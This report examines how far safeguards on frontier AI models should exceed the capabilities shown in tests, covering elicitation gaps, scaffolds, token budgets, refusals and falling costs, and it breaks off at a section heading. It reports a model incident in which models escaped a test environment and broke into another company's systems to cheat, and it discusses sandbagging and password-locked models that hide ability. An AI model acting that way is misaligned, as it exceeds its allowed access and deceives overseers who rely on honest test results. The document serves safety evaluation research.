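# Safety margins above demonstrated AI capabilities: how far protection should exceed what tests have shown

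## What a demonstrated capability proves and what it leaves open

In AI governance, a safety margin is the amount by which protection against an AI model exceeds what the model's demonstrated abilities require. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, test them for abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human help. The results influence how closely a company guards a model and whom it allows to use it. But a test shows only some of what a model can do, so a company that protects only against the abilities it has seen has no margin for the others.

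The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, set out the usual procedure in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). A developer first defines capability thresholds, the levels of ability that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. A common example is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in creating and deploying a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer then runs evaluations, structured tests of what the model can do. Some are exam-like question sets. Others test a single skill that experts regard as a bottleneck. The most demanding simulate a large part of an attack, for instance by having novices carry out a series of laboratory steps with and without the model's help. If the model reaches a threshold, it needs stronger safeguards, such as security against theft, filters on its answers, monitoring and restricted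 access.

A model's score depends heavily on how testers run the test. Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability through better prompting, tools, further training or more computing time. It often uses a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Testers also have to tell inability from refusal, because companies train models to decline dangerous requests, and a model that declines scores the same as one that does not know the answer. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that companies test each model with and without its safeguards. The test without safeguards estimates what the model could do for someone who had got around them. The paper adds that even both tests together give only a lower bound on the risk.

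### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A model that completes a task can do it, at least under the conditions of the test. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or it may result from a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too small a budget.

How much a failed test proves depends on how often testers miss an ability the model has. Suppose that a model without the ability always fails the test, and that a model with the ability fails with probability q because testers didn't elicit it. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by q. If testers miss a real ability one time in twenty, a failure cuts the odds to a twentieth. If they miss it half the time, the odds only halve. On the same assumptions, a success proves that the model has the ability. But nobody knows q. A central point of *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and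 cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) is that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited everything a model can do.

In their paper, the two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute conclude that security must at least guard against the abilities a model has demonstrated. Because those abilities are a lower bound on what the model can do, protection has to go further, and nobody can be certain how much further.

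Strictly, the middle step doesn't quite follow, because a lower bound may happen to be exact. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a dangerous hidden ability exists. The asymmetry alone shows only that the model may be able to do more. To show that protection has to go further, Barnett and Thiergart need evidence that models often can do more than tests show, and they have some. In the most striking case, a new scaffold raised one model's success rate at exploiting a class of software flaws from 5% to 71%. Given such cases, a developer that sets protection exactly at the demonstrated level is relying on the testers having missed nothing.

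Few specialists now dispute the asymmetry between showing that a model has a capability and showing that it lacks one. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it a commonplace, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Specialists disagree over how far to trust an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. For the Frontier Model Forum, this depends on how far the model scores below a threshold. Modest evidence is enough for a model far below it, since even a large measurement error would not bring the model close. Near the threshold, small gains in score could matter a great deal. Barnett and Thiergart are more sceptical, partly because a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task looks safe but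 might learn what it lacks from examples and instructions that a user supplies in the conversation.

### Floor, gap and margin

Some notation makes the problem easier to handle. Let F be the capability floor, the most that anyone has shown the model to do. Let G be the unseen gap between that floor and the model's true capability. The sum F + G is then the capability ceiling: the most anyone could get the model to do with any method and budget. Nobody observes the ceiling directly. Let M be the safety margin, so that protection is adequate for a model with capability F + M. Protection falls short when F + G is greater than F + M, which reduces to

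G > M.

F drops out. Whether a margin is wide enough depends on how much the test missed, and not on how capable the model looked.

G includes the elicitation gap, which is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what better methods available at the time could have drawn out. It also includes whatever later methods will add. Better testing moves ability from G to F without changing their sum, so more thorough tests can to some extent reduce the margin a developer needs. F means little without a record of how the testers arrived at it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI research, points out that a claim about capability that leaves out the elicitation method is a claim about only one test configuration.

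The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on this network. CAISI (2026) reported that the model reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models. In this example, F is 17 and the threshold is full takeover, at step 32. The real floor may be higher, because the best single run must have gone at least as far as the average.

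A developer can add a margin by acting before the model reaches the threshold. Without a margin, the developer waits until a test run reaches step 32. With a margin of 12 steps, it strengthens its safeguards as soon as a run reaches step 20. The distance between this trigger and the threshold is called a safety buffer. A score of 17 would not trigger action, which would be a mistake only if G, the number of steps by which the model's capability exceeds its test result, were 15 or more. For any model that stays below the trigger, the buffer fails only if G exceeds 12.

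The other way is to make safeguards stronger than the demonstrated ability requires. The developer sees a model complete 17 steps and installs protection fit for one that can complete 29. This protection also fails if G exceeds 12, but its practical weaknesses are different. A buffer works only if the warning level appears before the dangerous one, and Barnett and Thiergart describe ways it might not. Stronger safeguards need no warning, but they burden the developer from the first day, on harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. A developer cannot recall such a model or tighten its safeguards after release, so any safety margin has to be part of the decision to release it.

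Developers already use both kinds of margin. The Frontier Model Forum advises leaving "buffer room" for elicitation techniques to improve, or treating a test result as valid only for a limited time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly asks for a safety margin.

The number of steps a model completes may not show all it can do, because a run that gets stuck at one step never tests the later ones. AISI met this problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average but finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, so its floor on that network was 32 steps, not 22. The model never finished the attack on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which centres on the systems that run industrial equipment. AISI did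 not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-IT part. AISI had also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still rising at the cap.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of the same model finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the version had changed, this result does not measure how much the April test had missed. But anyone who had treated the April failure as the limit of Mythos Preview's ability, and set protection accordingly, would have been wrong within weeks.

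### What a test stands in for

A test result establishes a minimum capability only for the kind of task tested. Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real company or help a real novice make a pathogen, so they use proxy tasks, which resemble the harmful activity in some respects and leave out others. AISI limited its April finding accordingly, saying the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. The simulated networks had no active defenders and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

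By December 2026 AISI had a harder proxy, Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. Even the people who build these tests can misjudge what the next models will do. AISI had expected this one to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

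That result may overstate what a model would achieve against a real company and understate what it could achieve on the simulated one. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that made the attack easier than a real one: nobody was watching the network and responding, an important Windows protection was off, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could all improve the results.

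Biology gives the clearest measurements of the gap between performance on a test and performance in the real world. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a physical laboratory to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus. They randomly assigned the novices to work with the internet alone or with AI models as well. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But for 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people completed the stage with AI than without it, so AI may have given a modest benefit that the trial couldn't detect because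 so few people finished.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real constraint on somebody's path to harm. That distinction fits these results. A good laboratory protocol does not supply the materials or the practical skill needed to carry it out.

Proxy tests can provide some margin, since a developer that treats success on an easy proxy as the ability to do harm is already being cautious. But the size of that margin is unknown, and it can shrink or even be negative. Barnett and Thiergart note that real settings may bring out more capability than a narrow test does, because they permit approaches that the evaluators never tried. The laboratory result is already dated, because part of the barrier was the models' own errors, and newer models make fewer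 of them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice on points that 2026 models get right.

### Misuse and autonomous action call for different margins

How wide M should be also depends on who would use the unseen ability. If the worry is misuse, only the part of G that people can draw out matters. Barnett and Thiergart think tests can in principle deal with this, because the standard is clear: evaluators have to be better than attackers at finding what the model can do. Evaluators may have a version of the model that does not refuse, and the means to train it further for the dangerous task. If they still can't get the model to do the task, an amateur without those advantages probably won't either, and a modest margin may be enough.

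That reasoning holds only while evaluators keep their advantage over attackers. They lose most of it if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its parameters. A state with large resources and specialised staff might outdo the evaluators anyway, though it has little reason to try if it can reach its goal more cheaply without AI. Developers do not always compare their evaluators with likely attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework half marks on this point because it listed sensible elicitation methods but did not tie them to what attackers could be expected to achieve.

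When a model acts autonomously, human skill at elicitation no longer limits which abilities it can use. A model that pursues aims its developers did not intend could use abilities that no tester found, so all of G may count. It might also deliberately do badly on a test. Mahran argues that inferring from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability requires assuming that the model cooperated. An incident in July 2026 partly illustrates the risk. OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats this as a combination of dangerous ability and misaligned behaviour. The incident does not show how large G was, but the models used their skills for a purpose their operators had not set, on systems outside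 the test.

A model that is capable of harm may have no tendency to cause it. Good evidence about a model's tendencies would justify a narrower margin for autonomous behaviour, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can yet produce it, since a capable model might recognise a test and behave differently elsewhere. A developer worried about misuse can finish its tests before deciding whether to release the model, provided that nobody steals it first. But a misaligned model could do damage during training or internal use, so a margin against that danger has to be in place before the final tests begin.

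## Why tests find less than a model can do

The known causes of the elicitation gap are mostly mundane, and several often act at once. (Methods that nobody had invented at the time of the test are a separate matter.)

### Weak prompts and missing tools

The best-known case began with *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta that included tests of whether language models could exploit buffer overflows. A buffer overflow occurs when a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, overwriting the data next to it. For each test, the model was given a short, randomly generated program and had to supply an input that overflowed the block and set a neighbouring variable to a particular value. It earned half a point for changing the variable and a full point for setting the right value. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged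 0.05 points, and most models scored zero. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in this field.

Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same kind of test but changed the setup. In the Meta test, the model saw a whole source file and had to reply with a single string, without writing out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand considered this unrealistically hard, because human researchers form a hypothesis, try it and adjust. Their scaffold, Naptime, let the model reason at length, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts for exact calculations and watch the target program in a debugger. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and the software automatically checked whether an input had worked. GPT-4 Turbo's average score rose to 0.71 with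 one attempt and to 1.00 with ten.

The first and second figures are average scores that include half points, though people usually quote them as success rates of 5% and 71%. The difference matters for the first figure because when Glazunov and Brand repeated the Meta test, GPT-4 Turbo averaged only 0.02 and solved nothing outright. Every point came from changing the variable without hitting the value. With the original prompt and 20 attempts, the model reached 0.20, so extra attempts alone would not have revealed what it could do.

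The same scaffold helped weaker models much less. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a single attempt rose from 0.01 to 0.04, and smaller models generally had trouble using several tools in sequence. They struggled partly because the prompt did not include the fact that the program contained a flaw to exploit. Adding one sentence with this information raised the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash over 20 attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

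Naptime helped less on a second kind of test, in which the model had to crash a program by corrupting its memory. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16 on Meta's version of this test. Glazunov and Brand first installed software that reliably turns memory errors into crashes. This alone doubled the score to 0.32, so the original test had missed half of the successes. They also found that some programs had an unintended easy solution. With that removed, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt only from 0.26 to 0.32. It helped more over repeated attempts. After 20, the model reached 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 with the original prompt.

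Testers can correct for a weak set-up by giving the model the tools a human specialist would use and by trying several prompts. But they could not have told from the 2024 Meta scores that a debugger and some room to reason would make such a difference.

### Too little computing time

Nearly every test limits how many tokens a model may use, and a model that reaches the limit fails. Until late 2025 this seldom mattered much, because models tended to get stuck well before the limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes how that changed. AISI and the security company Irregular tested older and newer models with far higher limits than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's case. The newer models kept improving as the limit rose, and they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it went from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

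Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds only 5% of the time if testers stop at 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in budget, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add a little over 5 points.

A single long attempt is cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive when evaluators repeat many tasks many times. Neither cost nor lack of skill would be much of an obstacle to an attacker with one target. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated networks and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, without requiring technical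 sophistication from the person running the model.

A fixed token limit also cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens a model needs for a task grow roughly in line with the time a skilled human would need, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. These tasks include the complete attacks that testers worry about most. No model finished "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

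Outside cybersecurity, the effect of a larger budget differs greatly between benchmarks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five other benchmarks with budgets well above those typical of published evaluations. The larger budget raised scores by an average of 11.9 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard academic questions. It added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, though the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models. Scores rose by only 0.3 points on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budget is already large. They also rose by 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, even though the usual budget there is tiny, so testing with a small budget does not always understate a model's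 ability by much.

AISI's remedy is to report a curve of success against token budget instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the last score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat curve is better evidence of the model's limit, but it shows only that more tokens would not have helped with that scaffold.

### Too few attempts

A model that succeeds occasionally can look like one that never succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

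1 − (1 − p)^k.

Claude Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who made three attempts would have seen only failures about a third of the time. With a 5% success rate, a model would fail ten attempts in a row 60% of the time, and a tester would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At AISI's average cost, 59 attempts at one task would come to about $600.

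Whether one success in many attempts should count depends on whether the user can tell which attempt worked. An intruder who tries twenty exploits learns this at once, so the failures matter little. Someone following a laboratory protocol may not discover a mistake for weeks. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of such feedback by letting models submit answers repeatedly within a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they did not. These figures count a model's best answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a worse one, as often happened on HealthBench. Counting the best of many attempts therefore gives a fair estimate of what an attacker would get from a model in a break-in, but it may overstate the model's capability on tasks where success can't be checked quickly.

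### Refusals

Refusals lower a model's test score. If a model could correctly answer a fraction c of the dangerous questions but refuses a fraction r of them, it scores (1 − r) × c, assuming it refuses easy and hard questions at the same rate. For example, a model that could answer half the questions correctly but refuses 60% of all questions scores 20%.

The usual correction is to test a "helpful-only" model, a version that the developer has not trained to refuse or has trained to comply with everything. This works only if the version actually complies and is otherwise as capable as the released model. Bowen and colleagues reviewed company practice in early 2025 and found large differences. OpenAI had published results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had used a "low-refusal" version without stating how often it still refused. Meta had run security tests on models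 described as having no guardrails, but they still refused some requests. Google's published tests of dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, even though Google had noted in its documentation that refusals had become more frequent.

Testing was even harder for outside evaluators, since most of them had access only to the public version of a model. That has begun to change. For example, AISI ran its December 2026 tests without cyber safeguards.

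### No fine-tuning

A model may learn to do something during training and still not do it when a user asks. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples, can reveal such abilities. But researchers rarely know which hidden abilities an ordinary model has, so they can't easily tell how fully fine-tuning reveals them.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of that performance fine-tuning recovered without it. For tasks with long written answers, such as programming, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.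 Training on one kind of problem also recovered hidden ability on other kinds.

The recovery depended on good examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than that model but worse than it was with the password, and more of these examples did not close the gap. On one task, explaining the faults in a piece of code, even good examples left a large gap. When testers had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts, recovered most of the ability in many cases. The need for good examples is a weakness in the cases that Barnett and Thiergart worry about, because nobody can write example answers for an attack that no human has thought of.

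These experiments used fairly small models, and the researchers had installed the lock deliberately. An ability that goes unused for other reasons may be easier or harder to recover. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tests tougher locks, including one that changes the model's internal processing as well as its answers when the password is missing. A simple method that needed no examples or training recovered part of the ability that the locks suppressed.

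Outside such experiments, it is often unclear whether fine-tuning has revealed an ability or taught a new one. The difference hardly matters for the safety of an open-weight or stolen model, since anyone who has the parameters can do the same training. It matters more for a model that people can use only through a company's website, because fine-tuned results may exceed what those users could get. Testers who want a realistic lower bound on a model's abilities therefore fine-tune about as much as a plausible attacker could, while those who want to estimate an upper bound fine-tune more.

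A model may also recognise a test or underperform on purpose. Its test result is then still a valid lower bound, but it may be far below what the model can do.

### Tests that are too easy

A test cannot show more ability than its hardest task requires. Once models solve nearly every task, a much stronger model scores almost the same as a slightly stronger one.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has run into this problem with its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task, measured by how long humans typically take, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a collection of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model has even odds on tasks that would take a person two hours, not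 that the model itself works for two hours.

To find that point, METR needs tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less, and that even the newly expanded collection contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. This made the estimates very imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She added that human completion times for the longest tasks were often guesses.

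METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year. If a test's longest tasks are four times the current horizon, the best models would complete half of even those tasks after two doublings, or about seven months.

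Longer tasks are expensive to build and to time, and many important abilities can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of METR's attempts to test judgment, in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. The models had plenty of room to improve on this test, but expert scoring relies on opinion and takes far longer than scoring by a program.

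AISI also had too few hard tasks in cybersecurity, and it knowingly accepted low estimates. It limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task when estimating their horizons, because without the limit they succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The limit let AISI compare models with one another but understated what all of them could do. In its later estimates, raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the strongest models from roughly 2 hours to 14. (AISI uses a stricter version of the measure, which requires success 80% of the time.) For models from the preceding year, the higher limit also made the trend about 60% steeper, so the apparent speed of progress depends partly on how many tokens testers allow.

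### How large the gaps have been

The measured gaps run from a fraction of a percentage point to almost the full range of the scale.

| Test | What the testers changed | Effect on the result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo | Naptime scaffold, one attempt | 5% to 71% | Glazunov and Brand |
| Buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo | Naptime scaffold, ten attempts | 5% to 100% | Glazunov and Brand |
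| Buffer overflows, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Naptime scaffold, one attempt | 1% to 4% | Glazunov and Brand |
| Memory corruption (corrected tests), GPT-4 Turbo | Naptime scaffold, one attempt | 26% to 32% | Glazunov and Brand |
| Humanity's Last Exam, six models | 64,000 to 5 million tokens | +11.9 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
| SWE-Bench Pro, six models | 16 million to 30 million tokens | +0.3 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
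| Cyber tasks, strongest models | 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | 2-hour to 14-hour horizon | AISI |

The size of a gap depends on how poor the first test was, so adding a typical figure from such a list to every test result would be unreliable. Naptime's effect on buffer overflows was so large partly because the model was not allowed to reason in the Meta test. A developer that already uses good tools and large budgets should expect smaller gains from the same improvements. The famous cases are also a biased sample, since a new scaffold that changes nothing seldom gets much attention.

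The gap also depends on the model. The scaffold that greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, and McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks. A gap measured on last year's model may therefore understate the gap for this year's, even on the same test.

The gap on one task is an even weaker guide to the gap on another. Extra attempts and tokens seem to help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. A model can't check a biological protocol this way within a conversation, so a large gap in cybersecurity gives little reason to expect an equally large one in biology. It gives no reason to expect a small one either, because a biology test may miss ability for other reasons, such as refusals. Gaps in percentage points are also hard to compare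 when the starting scores differ. A model that scores 5% can gain 66 points from a better test, while a model that scores 90% can gain at most 10, however much the test has missed.

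## How a model can do more after it has been tested

Even a test that revealed everything a model could do at the time would go out of date. The model may stay the same for years while people find better ways to use it, pay less to run it and set many copies to work together. Testers could not have measured these gains because the necessary method, tool or budget did not yet exist.

### Putting different improvements on one scale

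A post-training enhancement is any improvement made after a model's main training run, such as fine-tuning, a new tool or a better scaffold. Enhancements are hard to compare, because ten extra points on a mathematics test may be a larger or smaller improvement than ten on a general-knowledge quiz. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how much more training computation the developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the enhancement.

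A researcher first scores a plain model trained with an amount of computation C. The researcher then adds the enhancement, records the new score, and estimates C′, the larger amount of training computation a plain model would need to reach that score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Toolformer, for example, is a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. A model without tools would therefore have needed more than 20 times Toolformer's training computation to match it on those tests. Toolformer also had a translation tool, but its translation did not improve significantly.

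Davidson and colleagues estimated gains for enhancements of five types. The table gives one example of each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | up to 10 times |
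| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible actions (LATS) | over 10 in programming | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing among answers | A second model picks the best of 100 | over 26 in mathematics | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the enhancements it studied improved performance by as much as training with more than five times the computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The paper puts the cost of the computation for training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000, and the cheapest enhancements, which needed less than 0.01%, would cost under $5,000. Many organisations that could not afford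 to train a frontier model could therefore afford to improve one.

The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had reason to pick flattering benchmarks. A high figure can also mean that extra training barely helps on a particular test. For one mathematics benchmark, their fitted curve implied a gain of 1.2 million, and they warned that some such estimates were implausibly high. The measure doesn't work when a plain model can't do the task, because no amount of computation then gives a matching score. This is a serious limitation for agents, whose abilities matter most for autonomous cyberattacks.

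The biggest enhancement since then has probably been reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated its effect in 2025 by comparing OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, from which o1 was probably made, and by comparing two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The central estimate was a tenfold gain for probably less than 20% more training computation, though results ranged from no gain to about a hundredfold. In the Claude comparison, about half the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, so reasoning training helped with a much wider range of tasks than a calculator or a web browser does. Epoch AI called several features of its method "quite suspicious", including its guesses about which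 model was built from which. Outside testers who examined GPT-4o at its release in May 2024 had no comparable method to try.

### New methods for an old model

Developers often keep improving a model after its main training run. In early experiments, METR (2024) tested agents built on successive versions of GPT-4 on fairly easy tasks. OpenAI's post-training had raised the agents' performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then tried better prompts, better tools and more computing time, but these had a smaller effect.

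Newer models can do some of this work themselves. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, asked strong models to write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, without retraining it. The tasks were questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. Each builder model received 195 questions with answers, wrote a scaffold, ran the weaker model inside it, studied the errors and tried again. The researchers then tested each finished scaffold on 3,900 questions. The best scaffold raised the weaker model's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91.

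Much of the improvement came from moving work out of the model and into ordinary code. On one of the four benchmarks, the best scaffolds used rules that could answer the questions. Whether the weaker model became more capable in such cases is debatable, but safety depends on what the model and its scaffold can do together. An attacker with access to the stronger model might use that instead. The weaker model becomes more dangerous mainly if the stronger one refuses the harmful task but will write harmless-looking software that helps the weaker one do it. The attacker would also need a way to check the results, since the builders in this experiment had correct answers to learn from.

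New scaffolds don't always help. METR (2026) compared its standard scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the specialised coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that neither product gave Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer time horizon. *Beyond the Model* (2026) examined a software benchmark on which complex scaffolds had beaten a minimal one by 9.6 and 13.6 percentage points with weaker models, and found that the advantage generally shrank as the models improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) shows a similar pattern in published software-engineering results. GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, and some of that smaller range may come from the difference between the two Claude models.

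These results seem to conflict with the Naptime experiments, in which the stronger model gained far more than the weaker one. A likely explanation is that a model needs a certain level of skill to use a complex scaffold at all, but has little left to gain on a benchmark it already mostly solves. If so, a model that gains little on a familiar benchmark may still have plenty of room to improve on harder tasks.

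A new scaffold can raise a model's score in two ways. It may make the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally, in which case the original testers could have found the ability by making more attempts. Or it may let the model solve tasks that it could not have solved with the old scaffold in any number of attempts. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) tries to separate these two effects by giving agents many attempts at each task. It also describes an optimised scaffold that raised the average success rate on a first attempt but left the agent less able to solve harder problems. Such a scaffold doesn't lower the capability ceiling, because anyone can go back to the old one.

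### Cheaper use

A dangerous ability that is too expensive to use today may be affordable next year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

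Suppose an attacker has $1,000 and each attempt costs $10, the average AISI paid in its long cyber tests. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the attacker can make 100 attempts and has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If the price falls 13-fold in a year, the same $1,000 buys 1,300 attempts and the chance rises to 73%, even though the model is no better at any single attempt.

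The attacker could also spend the savings on longer attempts. After a 13-fold fall in price, the same money buys 13 times as many tokens, or about 3.7 doublings of the token budget. At the rate in AISI's example, those doublings would add about 20 percentage points to the success rate.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given score falls five- to tenfold a year, and it cites earlier estimates for particular benchmarks and performance levels that range from about threefold to a thousandfold. The next table shows how the choice of estimate changes the example.

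| Fall in price over the year | Attempts for $1,000 | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% |
| 5-fold | 500 | 39% |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 63% |
| 13-fold | 1,300 | 73% |

Even 13-fold may be too low for the abilities that worry developers most. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest just after AI first reaches a level of performance, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A newly discovered dangerous ability would be in that early period of fast decline.

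However, these figures track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which is usually a newer one. Someone who keeps using the old model saves money only if its owner cuts the price or the hardware and software that run it improve. The 1,300 attempts would therefore probably come from a newer model, and two models with equal exam scores may not be equally good at breaking into a network. But if a developer argues that its model is safe because the harmful task would cost too much, that argument weakens every year, whichever model the attacker uses.

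### Many agents at once

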